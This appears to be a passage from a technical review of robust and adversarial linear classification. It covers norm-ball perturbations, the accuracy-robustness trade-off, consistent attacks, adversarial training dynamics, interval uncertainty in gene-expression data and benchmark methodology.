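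The tuning procedure also rewarded even and sparse weights directly, so the experiment does not show how the five penalties would compare if users tuned for accuracy alone.

In both tasks, the opponent's possible changes also don't form a simple norm ball. An opponent can add or remove a given word only once, so changing ten words lowers the score by at most the sum of the ten largest weights, while the sum-norm ball allows a drop of ten times the largest weight. In the PDF task, the opponent could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one might break the file. Only keywords that count as evidence of a legitimate file therefore help the opponent, and large weights on suspicious keywords do no harm. This is why the octagonal SVM was more secure than the ordinary SVM on the PDF files, even though its weights were less even.

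Demontis and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that classifiers would label it an 8. Small changes to many pixels blurred the digit slightly, while large changes to a few pixels left obvious marks. The ordinary SVM was more resistant to the small changes, and the SVM that penalizes its largest weight was more resistant to the large ones.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

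Testing a classifier with random noise is a poor measure of its robustness to an adversary. Suppose a linear classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images gives each of its 784 features a weight of 1/28 or −1/28, so ‖w‖ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 28. Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on each feature changes the score by a standard deviation of 0.1, but an adversary who changes each feature by at most 0.1 can change the score by as much as 2.8.

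An input with a score of 1 is ten standard deviations from the boundary, so this noise would cause a misclassification about once in 10²³ tries. The opponent can cause the same error by changing each feature by only 0.036, a weakness that no realistic amount of random testing would reveal.

Both perturbations have a Euclidean length of about 2.8, but only the part along w affects the classifier's score. For random noise, that part is typically about 1/√d of the total length, so the noise must be about √d times as long as an adversarially chosen perturbation to have the same effect.

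*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an early example with input dimension d = 2,500. Random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to fool a linear classifier 1% of the time. This ratio is below √2,500 = 50 because the noise only has to fool the classifier in the most harmful 1% of random directions. For Gaussian noise, the ratio is 50/2.33, or about 21.

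An opponent benefits even from partial control over the perturbation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, let the opponent choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of k dimensions. The subspace typically contains a share k/d of the squared length of the weight vector w, so the perturbation must be about √(d/k) times the distance to the boundary to reach it. With 100,000 features, random noise must be about 316 times that distance, but about 10 times is enough if the opponent controls a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

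The ratio also depends on the norm and on w. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that, up to constants set by the tolerated failure rate, it is

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖∗ / ‖w‖

for noise drawn uniformly from a ball whose norm has exponent p. For the Euclidean norm (p = 2) this is √d. For the maximum norm it becomes ‖w‖₁/‖w‖, which is 28 for the classifier with even weights, about 22 for a w with a random direction, and 1 for a classifier that uses a single feature. Sparse weights thus close the gap for this norm.

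Correlated noise can also close the gap between random and adversarial perturbations. For Gaussian noise, Franceschi and colleagues find that the ratio depends on the share of the total variance that lies along w. If that share is 1%, the ratio is about 10, however many features there are. A fault that shifts many readings together can therefore be nearly as harmful as an adversarial perturbation, and independent noise would be a poor test for it as well.

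The same contrast appears in regression. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies regression with Gaussian inputs and squared loss, where the predictor must be robust to all but a chosen fraction of perturbations. The extra loss from this requirement vanishes as the number of features grows, but the extra loss from requiring robustness to every perturbation does not.

### When clean and robust accuracy conflict

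Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong after the opponent's best move. With unlimited data, one can calculate both exactly for two equally large Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a common covariance Σ. With b = 0:

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ρ‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting ρ = 0 gives the clean error. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) notes that w = Σ⁻¹μ gives the lowest clean error, and that the most robust classifier is also linear.

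If Σ = σ²I and the ball is Euclidean, both goals lead to the same classifier, with w along μ, but it may still be fragile. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses the example ‖μ‖ = 3σ, where the clean error is about 0.1%. By the formula above, a chosen perturbation of length 2σ raises the error to 16%, whereas a random one of the same length in 784 dimensions leaves it at about 0.1%. Inputs in 784 dimensions are typically 28σ from their own class mean, so the chosen perturbation is small compared with the ordinary variation within a class.

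With a maximum-norm ball the two goals usually conflict. The numerator in the formula is then at most the sum of |w_j|(|μ_j| − ρ), and by Cauchy–Schwarz the best weights are proportional to

sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − ρ, 0)

The robust classifier drops every feature whose mean the opponent can cancel and reduces the influence of the others.

For example, let σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, and suppose there is one strong feature with mean 1 and 100 weak features, each with mean 0.2.

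| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1.3% | 36% |
| Best against the opponent | 16% | 21% |

The weak features together carry most of the information, but the adversary can remove everything they contribute. Using them is right if nobody tampers with the inputs, and more data would not remove this conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack.

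Euclidean balls also cause a conflict when the features have unequal variances. The most robust w is then proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ for some positive λ, which points in a different direction from Σ⁻¹μ unless μ is an eigenvector of Σ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves a related theorem that, in its own model with unlimited data, any positive radius lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount except in the simplest case.

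### Limited data

With limited data, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculated both errors for two Gaussian classes when the numbers of examples and features are both very large and their ratio is fixed. They found a threshold for this ratio. Below it, some boundary almost certainly leaves every training ball on the correct side, and above it none does. The threshold depends on the radius, the norm, the means and the covariance. The effect on clean accuracy depends on both the threshold and the norm:

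| Perturbation ball | Some boundary separates the balls | No boundary separates the balls |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | No effect | Improves |
| Maximum norm | Worsens | Improves at first, then worsens as ρ grows |

The Euclidean row is consistent with the earlier result that giving every point the same Euclidean radius only strengthens the penalty on w. The stronger penalty reduces overfitting when no boundary separates the balls, but it does not change the widest-margin boundary when the balls can be separated.

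For a fixed amount of data, raising a maximum-norm radius can move the problem from the first column to the second. This probably explains why clean accuracy in their results falls, rises and falls again as the radius grows. A user who tries only two or three radii could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether adversarial training helps.

An explicit penalty on w matters more as the perturbation radius grows. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors for different combinations of attack and penalty. They found that penalising the dual of the attack norm can give much better clean and robust accuracy than other penalties, especially when data are scarce and perturbations are large. For attacks that make small changes to every feature, this penalty is ‖w‖₁.

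Features can also differ in how useful they are and how easily an adversary can alter them. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) model several types of feature at once in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They find that defending the non-robust features during training helps, and that protecting all features equally works well.

### Perturbations that leave the true class unchanged

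One flaw of robust error is that a perfect classifier can score badly on it. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians and a true boundary through the origin determines the labels. In this setting, the 2024 results of Vilucchio and colleagues reduce to simple geometry. The clean error is the angle between the trained w and the true one, divided by 180°. The robust error adds the fraction of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ρ of the trained boundary.

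As the angle shrinks, the clean error falls but the error added by the perturbation grows, because more of the inputs near the boundary are classified correctly before they are perturbed. A remark in the paper reverses both trends. With ρ = 0.5 and an angle of zero, the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust error is 38%. All of those errors are inputs that the adversary has moved across the true boundary, so their true class has changed too.

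Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore count only consistent attacks, which change the prediction without changing the input's true score. The perturbation must be perpendicular to the true weight vector, so it can use only w⊥, the part of w that is perpendicular to it as well. For a Euclidean ball, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

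ρ‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|

with b = 0. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, ‖w⊥‖ = ‖w‖ sin θ, so the restriction shrinks the opponent's radius from ρ to ρ sin θ. For ρ = 0.5 this gives:

| Angle from the true w | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error, consistent attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 38.3% | 9.7% |
| 0° | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

By the usual measure, reducing the angle from 30° to 10° hardly helps. Under consistent attacks it removes about two thirds of the errors.

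The main theorem of the 2026 paper gives the limits of these errors for a classifier trained adversarially on Gaussian data, again with a fixed number of examples per feature. Simulations with 500 features already match the formulas well. All the errors fall as the amount of data grows, and the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the usual robust error. The error under consistent attacks never reaches zero with a finite number of examples per feature, because even the best possible method leaves some angle between the two weight vectors.

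In the paper's example, a consistent Euclidean attack needs a radius of only about 1/√d times the typical input length (3.6% for d = 784 features) to flip half the labels. Maximum-norm attacks do less damage at the radius the paper treats as equivalent. This is unsurprising because the scaling makes the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations touch the Euclidean ball from inside, so the ball contains the whole cube.

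Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro also studied classifiers that see many noisy features derived from a smaller set of hidden ones. Over a moderate range, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks but slightly raised the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. With the logistic loss and Euclidean balls, both trends reverse when the number of features per example becomes extremely large. The share of newly wrong inputs then falls because the trained w is almost unrelated to the true rule, so clean error approaches 50% and the opponent has fewer correct predictions to overturn.

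These results depend on the inputs being Gaussian. Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, since an input far from the true boundary could move closer to it without changing class. The last column of the table is therefore a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks.

### How training behaves

The formulas above describe the trained classifier. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes how the classifier changes during training by stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step. The adversary can move each input within a Euclidean ball, and the inputs come from two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. The main theorem covers logistic regression, among other models. It shows that, over a number of steps proportional to the number of features d, the adversarial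 loss stays within a constant times d^(−ε) of a curve that can be calculated in advance, for any ε below ½ and with probability very close to 1. With ε near ½, multiplying d by 100 shrinks this bound almost tenfold. The theorem assumes that w stays bounded and nonzero, since ‖w‖ has no gradient at zero.

Sabelli gets more specific results for squared loss with a single Gaussian class, which is regression rather than classification. If training converges, it reaches a ridge regression solution whose penalty depends on the size of ‖w‖ relative to the remaining error. No constant step size guarantees that every step brings w closer to the best robust solution, although one does for ordinary noiseless least squares.

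Feng and Paudice study the adversarial logistic loss with maximum-norm balls, using gradient descent on the full training set with a constant step size. They assume that some boundary separates all the balls. Their first theorem states that, for any step size, the direction of w converges to the one that leaves the largest margin around the balls. After t steps the distance between the two directions is at most of order

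ln(ln t) / ln t

An earlier proof needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. A small example shows that the new rate is the best possible. Take positive inputs at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with ρ = 0.25 and b = 0. Ordinary training ends with w along (2, 1). Adversarial training ends with w along (1, 0), because the opponent can cancel the second feature of the first input. For large t, the formula closely approximates the distance from (1, 0), giving 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Since the ordinary and robust directions are only 0.46 apart, stopping early can leave the classifier well short of the robust one.

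For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large step size can bring the loss down to roughly 1/T² after T steps, and the loss eventually falls at every step. The second theorem shows that neither holds for adversarial training in general. For any ρ between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/ρ, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ρ, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss increases infinitely often.

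The data set has one example, whose first feature is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ features are each 1/(4T²). The opponent can cancel all the small features, so their weights should be zero. But the slope of ρ|w_j| is ρ or −ρ however small w_j is, so each step overshoots and the weights keep crossing zero. Each weight stays small, but there are so many that ‖w‖₁ is large. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but leave too little time for the first weight to grow.

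For T = 100 the construction needs 1.6 billion features, so it is far from a typical problem. On any fixed data set with separable balls, the first theorem still implies that the loss falls roughly as 1/t in the long run. The construction does show that no single number of steps is enough for every data set, even when a robust classifier exists and uses only one feature.

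## Tests on gene-expression and benchmark data

In most of the tests so far, the researchers added the noise themselves, so they knew how large it was. Users with real data have to choose the radii without knowing this. If they can repeat a measurement, as laboratories that measure gene activity can, they can estimate the radii from how much the readings vary. Benchmark studies mostly use data that someone else recorded once. Without repeated measurements, users usually try several radii and keep the one that gives the fewest errors on held-out data.

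### Intervals from repeated readings

Molecular profiling measures thousands of gene transcripts, proteins or other molecules in each tissue sample. In *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers*, Bhattacharyya, Grate and colleagues (2004) treat each measurement as a feature. They separate samples, such as normal and tumour tissue, with a sparse hyperplane, a linear classifier in which most weights are zero.

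The patent application *Apparatus and method for classifying multi-dimensional biological data* (El Ghaoui and Natsoulis, 2007) attaches an interval to every gene in every sample. The interval can be the range of repeated readings or reflect any other experimental uncertainty. A single number γ widens or narrows all the intervals together. One use of the method is to predict what a new drug does from the genes whose activity it changes, for example whether it belongs with fenofibrate, clofibrate and gemfibrozil, which doctors prescribe for high blood lipids.

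A sample's true profile then lies somewhere in a box. If s₁, …, s_d are the half-widths of its intervals, the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − score + γ(s₁|w₁| + … + s_d|w_d|))

and minimising the total over all samples is a linear program. Wang and Pardalos credit El Ghaoui's group with this interval version of the worst-case classifier. The program can also give more weight to errors on the smaller class. With 5 drugs of one kind among 100, a mistake on one of the 5 counts 20 times and a mistake on one of the others about 1.05 times.

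The range of a few readings may not contain the true value or the next reading. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the range of n readings misses the true value only when all n errors have the same sign, which has probability 2 × (½)ⁿ. The next reading falls outside the range if it is the largest or smallest of all n + 1 readings, which has probability 2/(n + 1).

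| Readings | Range contains the true value | Range contains the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 39 | practically always | 95% |

The middle column applies if only the training inputs are noisy, and the last column applies if later inputs will be noisy too. With three readings, setting γ = 1 protects a gene against only half of the later readings.

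The widths also vary by chance. For Gaussian errors and three readings, the half-width averages 0.85σ, with a standard deviation of 0.44σ. Estimating σ from the same readings is no more accurate, since the typical error is also about half the estimate. Three readings therefore give no reason to prefer either an interval or a Gaussian.

### Which genes the classifier keeps

El Ghaoui and Natsoulis also offer an approximation that moves the uncertainty outside the hinge loss. Let S_j be the sum of gene j's half-widths over all samples. The total worst-case loss is then at most

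ordinary total hinge loss + γ(S₁|w₁| + … + S_d|w_d|)

This is a penalty on the sum norm of w, with a separate strength for each gene. It is looser than the exact loss because it applies to every sample, including those far outside the margin. For the earlier input with a score of 1.4 and half-widths of 0.5 and 0.2, the worst-case score is 0.94, so the exact loss is 0.06, while the approximation gives 0.46.

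The approximation also does not use information about which samples had the bad readings. This can help when the intervals come from few readings. A half-width from three readings is typically off by about 52% of its average, but the sum over 100 samples with equally noisy readings is off by only about 5%. The exact version uses each interval separately, so if a gene's three readings happen to agree in one sample, it treats that gene as almost error-free there.

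If no boundary separates the training data, the approximate loss equals the exact worst-case loss under a different uncertainty model, in which each gene j has a disturbance budget of γS_j that can be divided among the samples in any way. Xu and colleagues later used the same proof for a single budget. But gene-expression studies usually have far more genes than samples, so some boundary almost always separates the data.

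In the separable case, the user can avoid choosing γ by requiring every score to be at least 1 and minimising the penalty alone. If each gene has the same half-width in every sample, the solution is the boundary that lets all the intervals widen by the largest factor before any box touches it.

Suppose gene A has a value of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with an uncertainty interval of half-width 1, while gene B has values of 1 and −1, with a half-width of 0.2. An ordinary SVM has w along (2, 1) and relies mainly on gene A. Its boundary touches the boxes formed by these intervals once the intervals are 2.3 times as wide. A boundary that uses only gene B doesn't touch the boxes until the intervals are 5 times as wide, so the interval classifier gives gene A zero weight.

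Dropping gene A does little harm here. If the errors are independent Gaussians with σ equal to the half-widths, the best weights are proportional to (2, 25) and put each class 5.4 standard deviations from the boundary. Using gene B alone gives 5, and the ordinary SVM gives 2.5.

Linear programs typically have sparse solutions. A linear program with one constraint for each sample has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than samples, so with 100 samples, that solution uses at most 100 of the thousands of genes. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis value this because a short list of genes requires less computation and is easier to interpret.

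They also simplify the data and the weights. They set a reading to zero if its scaled interval contains zero, because zero is then a possible true value. With γ = 1, a change in activity of 0.3 with a half-width of 0.5 becomes zero. They suppose that each weight may be wrong by up to δ. This can lower a sample's score by at most δ times the sum norm of x, so a classifier trained to withstand such errors still works after the user deletes every weight smaller than δ. They caution that filtering the readings can change the errors on new samples, even if it doesn't change the training errors.

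### Errors that average out across samples

An interval for each reading allows all the errors in a class to be in the same direction. Repeated experiments give good reason to doubt that they are, since independent errors largely cancel when averaged over many samples.

Suppose 100 genes each have class means 0.6 apart, every reading has independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and there are 50 samples in each class. If measurement is the only source of variation, the difference between two class means has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of 0.6 is very unlikely to be chance. A classifier using one gene would misclassify 27% of new samples, but one using all 100 genes with equal weights would put each class mean 6 standard deviations from the boundary and make almost no errors.

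With intervals of half-width 0.5, the worst-case classifier uses none of these genes. As in adversarial training, w is zero if no gene's class means differ by more than twice its half-width, and here they differ by only 0.6, while twice the half-width is 1. Reducing γ below 0.6 means the classifier can use the genes again, but the box is then narrower than the width inferred from the readings.

The logistic version of the method makes the selection rule easier to see. In ordinary logistic regression, the solution matches two totals for every gene. One is the gene's total activity in the positive samples. The other is its total over all samples, each weighted by the predicted probability that the sample is positive. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis show that intervals relax this requirement, so the two totals may differ by as much as

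γ · (sum over samples of half-width × probability given to the wrong label)

A gene gets a non-zero weight only if the mismatch reaches this limit, meaning that measurement errors, even if all in the same direction, could not explain the pattern without that gene. The approximate version leaves out the probabilities, which makes the limit larger. Starting from w = 0, where every probability is one half, it needs class means four half-widths apart instead of two.

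El Ghaoui and Natsoulis do allow errors to average out in a third version, based on the minimax probability machine. This classifier finds the boundary with the best guaranteed accuracy on both classes, under every distribution with the observed class means and covariances. It uses the same Chebyshev factor as the chance-constrained classifiers, but its covariance describes the spread of a whole class. For the interval version, they assume that errors average out in the class means, and widen only each sample's distance from its class mean.

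If two Gaussian classes have means 4 units apart along w and each has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, the guarantee without intervals limits the error to 20%, while the real error at the halfway boundary is 2.3%. If each sample can move by up to 0.25 along w within its interval, the limit rises to 27%. Independent noise with σ = 0.25 would raise the limit from 20% to only 21%, because random errors are as likely to bring a sample closer to its class mean as to push it away.

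Even 21% is too high if later readings come from the same instrument. In that case 20% was the right figure, because the observed spread of each class already includes the measurement error and adding it again counts it twice.

Intervals can also be combined with some probability information. Bhadra and colleagues use each feature's range and mean in a chance constraint. They describe their classifiers as less conservative than existing ones, with wider margins, and therefore expect them to generalise better. The reduction in conservatism can be large. For 50 equally weighted genes with independent errors and ‖w‖ = 1, a box allows for a drop in the score of 7.1 half-widths, while the earlier exponential bound allows for 2.4 at κ = 0.95. But the margin is wider partly because the constraint requires less protection, so only the error on new data can show whether the classifier is better.

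### Benchmark comparisons with tuned radii

Maggioni and Spinelli tested their kernel classifiers on 12 benchmark data sets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, ten with two classes and two with more. They split each data set at random 96 times, using 75% of the records for training in the main comparison, and averaged the error rate on the held-out records. They compared the ordinary classifier with robust ones based on the Euclidean, maximum and sum norms, and reported the best combination of kernel and data transformation for each data set.

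*A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* (2023) uses norm balls to model input uncertainty in a relative of the SVM that fits a separate hyperplane for each class. The balls around all training inputs have the same radius. Accuracies for the linear version are averages over 50 runs. The robust model was more accurate than the ordinary one in four of six cases. It was less accurate on the Fuel data set, where a Gaussian kernel had worked best.

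Four wins out of six is weak evidence. If robustness made no difference, the robust model would have a 34% chance of winning at least four times. The evidence would be even weaker if the robust model was credited with a win whenever the best of its three norms beat the ordinary model. Four equally good methods would each come first a quarter of the time, so the best robust version would beat the ordinary one in 4.5 cases out of 6 on average.

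The same problem affects larger collections of data sets. On 12 data sets, a single robust method with no real advantage would beat the ordinary classifier ten or more times with probability 2%. Taking the best of three such methods on each data set raises the probability to 39%. The usual remedy is to choose the norm, the radius and the kernel on validation data, then use the test records once. The ordinary classifier needs the same procedure, with an equally thorough search over C.

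Repeating the splits reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to. For example, two classifiers might disagree on about 5% of the records in a data set of 200. With 96 splits and a quarter of the records held out each time, each classifier makes 4,800 test predictions, but these cover the same 200 records about 24 times each. If the predictions were independent, the difference in error would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 200 distinct records, it is about 1.6 points. A gain of one point amounts to two records, and detecting it reliably at this rate of disagreement would take at least 2,000 records.

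In the twin-hyperplane study, the linear classifiers did particularly well with maximum-norm balls and one of the two rules for combining the hyperplanes. The paper's explanation is that these boxes are the widest sets, so the most conservative model was also the most accurate. But at the same radius, a box allows more uncertainty than the other two balls, so it may have done better only because a larger radius suited the data. Tuning the radius separately for each norm would distinguish between the two explanations.

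### Why ordinary test data say little about protection

A random split of benchmark data puts the same kind of collection errors into the training and test sets. Such a test suits neither the best-case classifier, which is designed for inputs cleaner than the training data, nor the worst-case classifier, which is designed for noisier ones.

An ordinary method can learn a good boundary for these noisy inputs without modelling the noise if it has enough records. When records are few, an uncertainty radius can still help by preventing overfitting. But if every record has the same Euclidean radius, an ordinary linear SVM with a smaller C gives the same classifier, by the worst-case equivalence shown earlier.

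A box uncertainty set may make the boundary depend on fewer features, which adjusting C cannot do. An SVM with a sum-norm penalty has much the same effect, so it is the fairer baseline for a box. For a classifier with intervals of different widths, the matching baseline is a sum-norm penalty with a tuned strength, applied after rescaling every feature to the same variance.

Researchers can test whether the individual radii matter by shuffling them among the training examples and training again. Shuffling preserves the average radius but removes the information about which examples are unreliable. If the accuracy stays the same, the improvement came from shrinking w in general.

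Tests that compare a bound with a Gaussian on the same data are rarer, and they often change something else too. Yang compared Bi and Zhang's classifier with a cautious one that leads to an SOCP, and notes that the two have similar geometry and formulas. The main difference is that Bi and Zhang's method requires a much lower probability of classifying the original input correctly, so the comparison is mostly between optimism and caution. Tzelepis and colleagues came closer by testing round Gaussians against Power SVM, but their test also compared an average loss with a best-case one. A cleaner experiment would give a worst-case ball and an averaged Gaussian the same noise estimates, tune one overall multiplier for each, and test both on inputs with the noise they were built for.

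### Choosing a radius in practice

*Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) describes choosing the "right" radius as the main problem in robust machine learning. Users can often set other hyperparameters, the settings picked before training, by validation. They can set a radius this way too, but the radius with the lowest error on the validation data may not be the one that protects against later noise.

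In the earlier example of one strong feature and 100 weak ones, a user with plenty of clean validation data would choose a radius of zero, even though the resulting classifier does badly against an opponent. To select a protective radius by validation, the user has to perturb the validation inputs, which again requires an estimate of the noise.

Repeated readings of the same sample can serve as the perturbed inputs, without assuming that the noise is Gaussian or confined to a ball. The user holds out whole samples, so that no sample appears in both training and validation, and classifies each reading of a held-out sample separately instead of classifying their average. The validation error then reflects the actual measurement noise, including any correlations between features. The user can use that error to tune the radius, or σ for a Gaussian method.

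This matters most when a laboratory trains on averages but later takes only one reading. With σ = 0.5 and three readings per training sample, the error has a standard deviation of 0.29 in the training averages and 0.5 in later inputs. A later input looks like a training input with extra noise of standard deviation √(0.25 − 0.083) = 0.41. For a chance constraint with κ = 0.95, the radius should be 1.64 × 0.41 = 0.67. Using the full σ would give 0.82, which counts the noise already in the training data twice.
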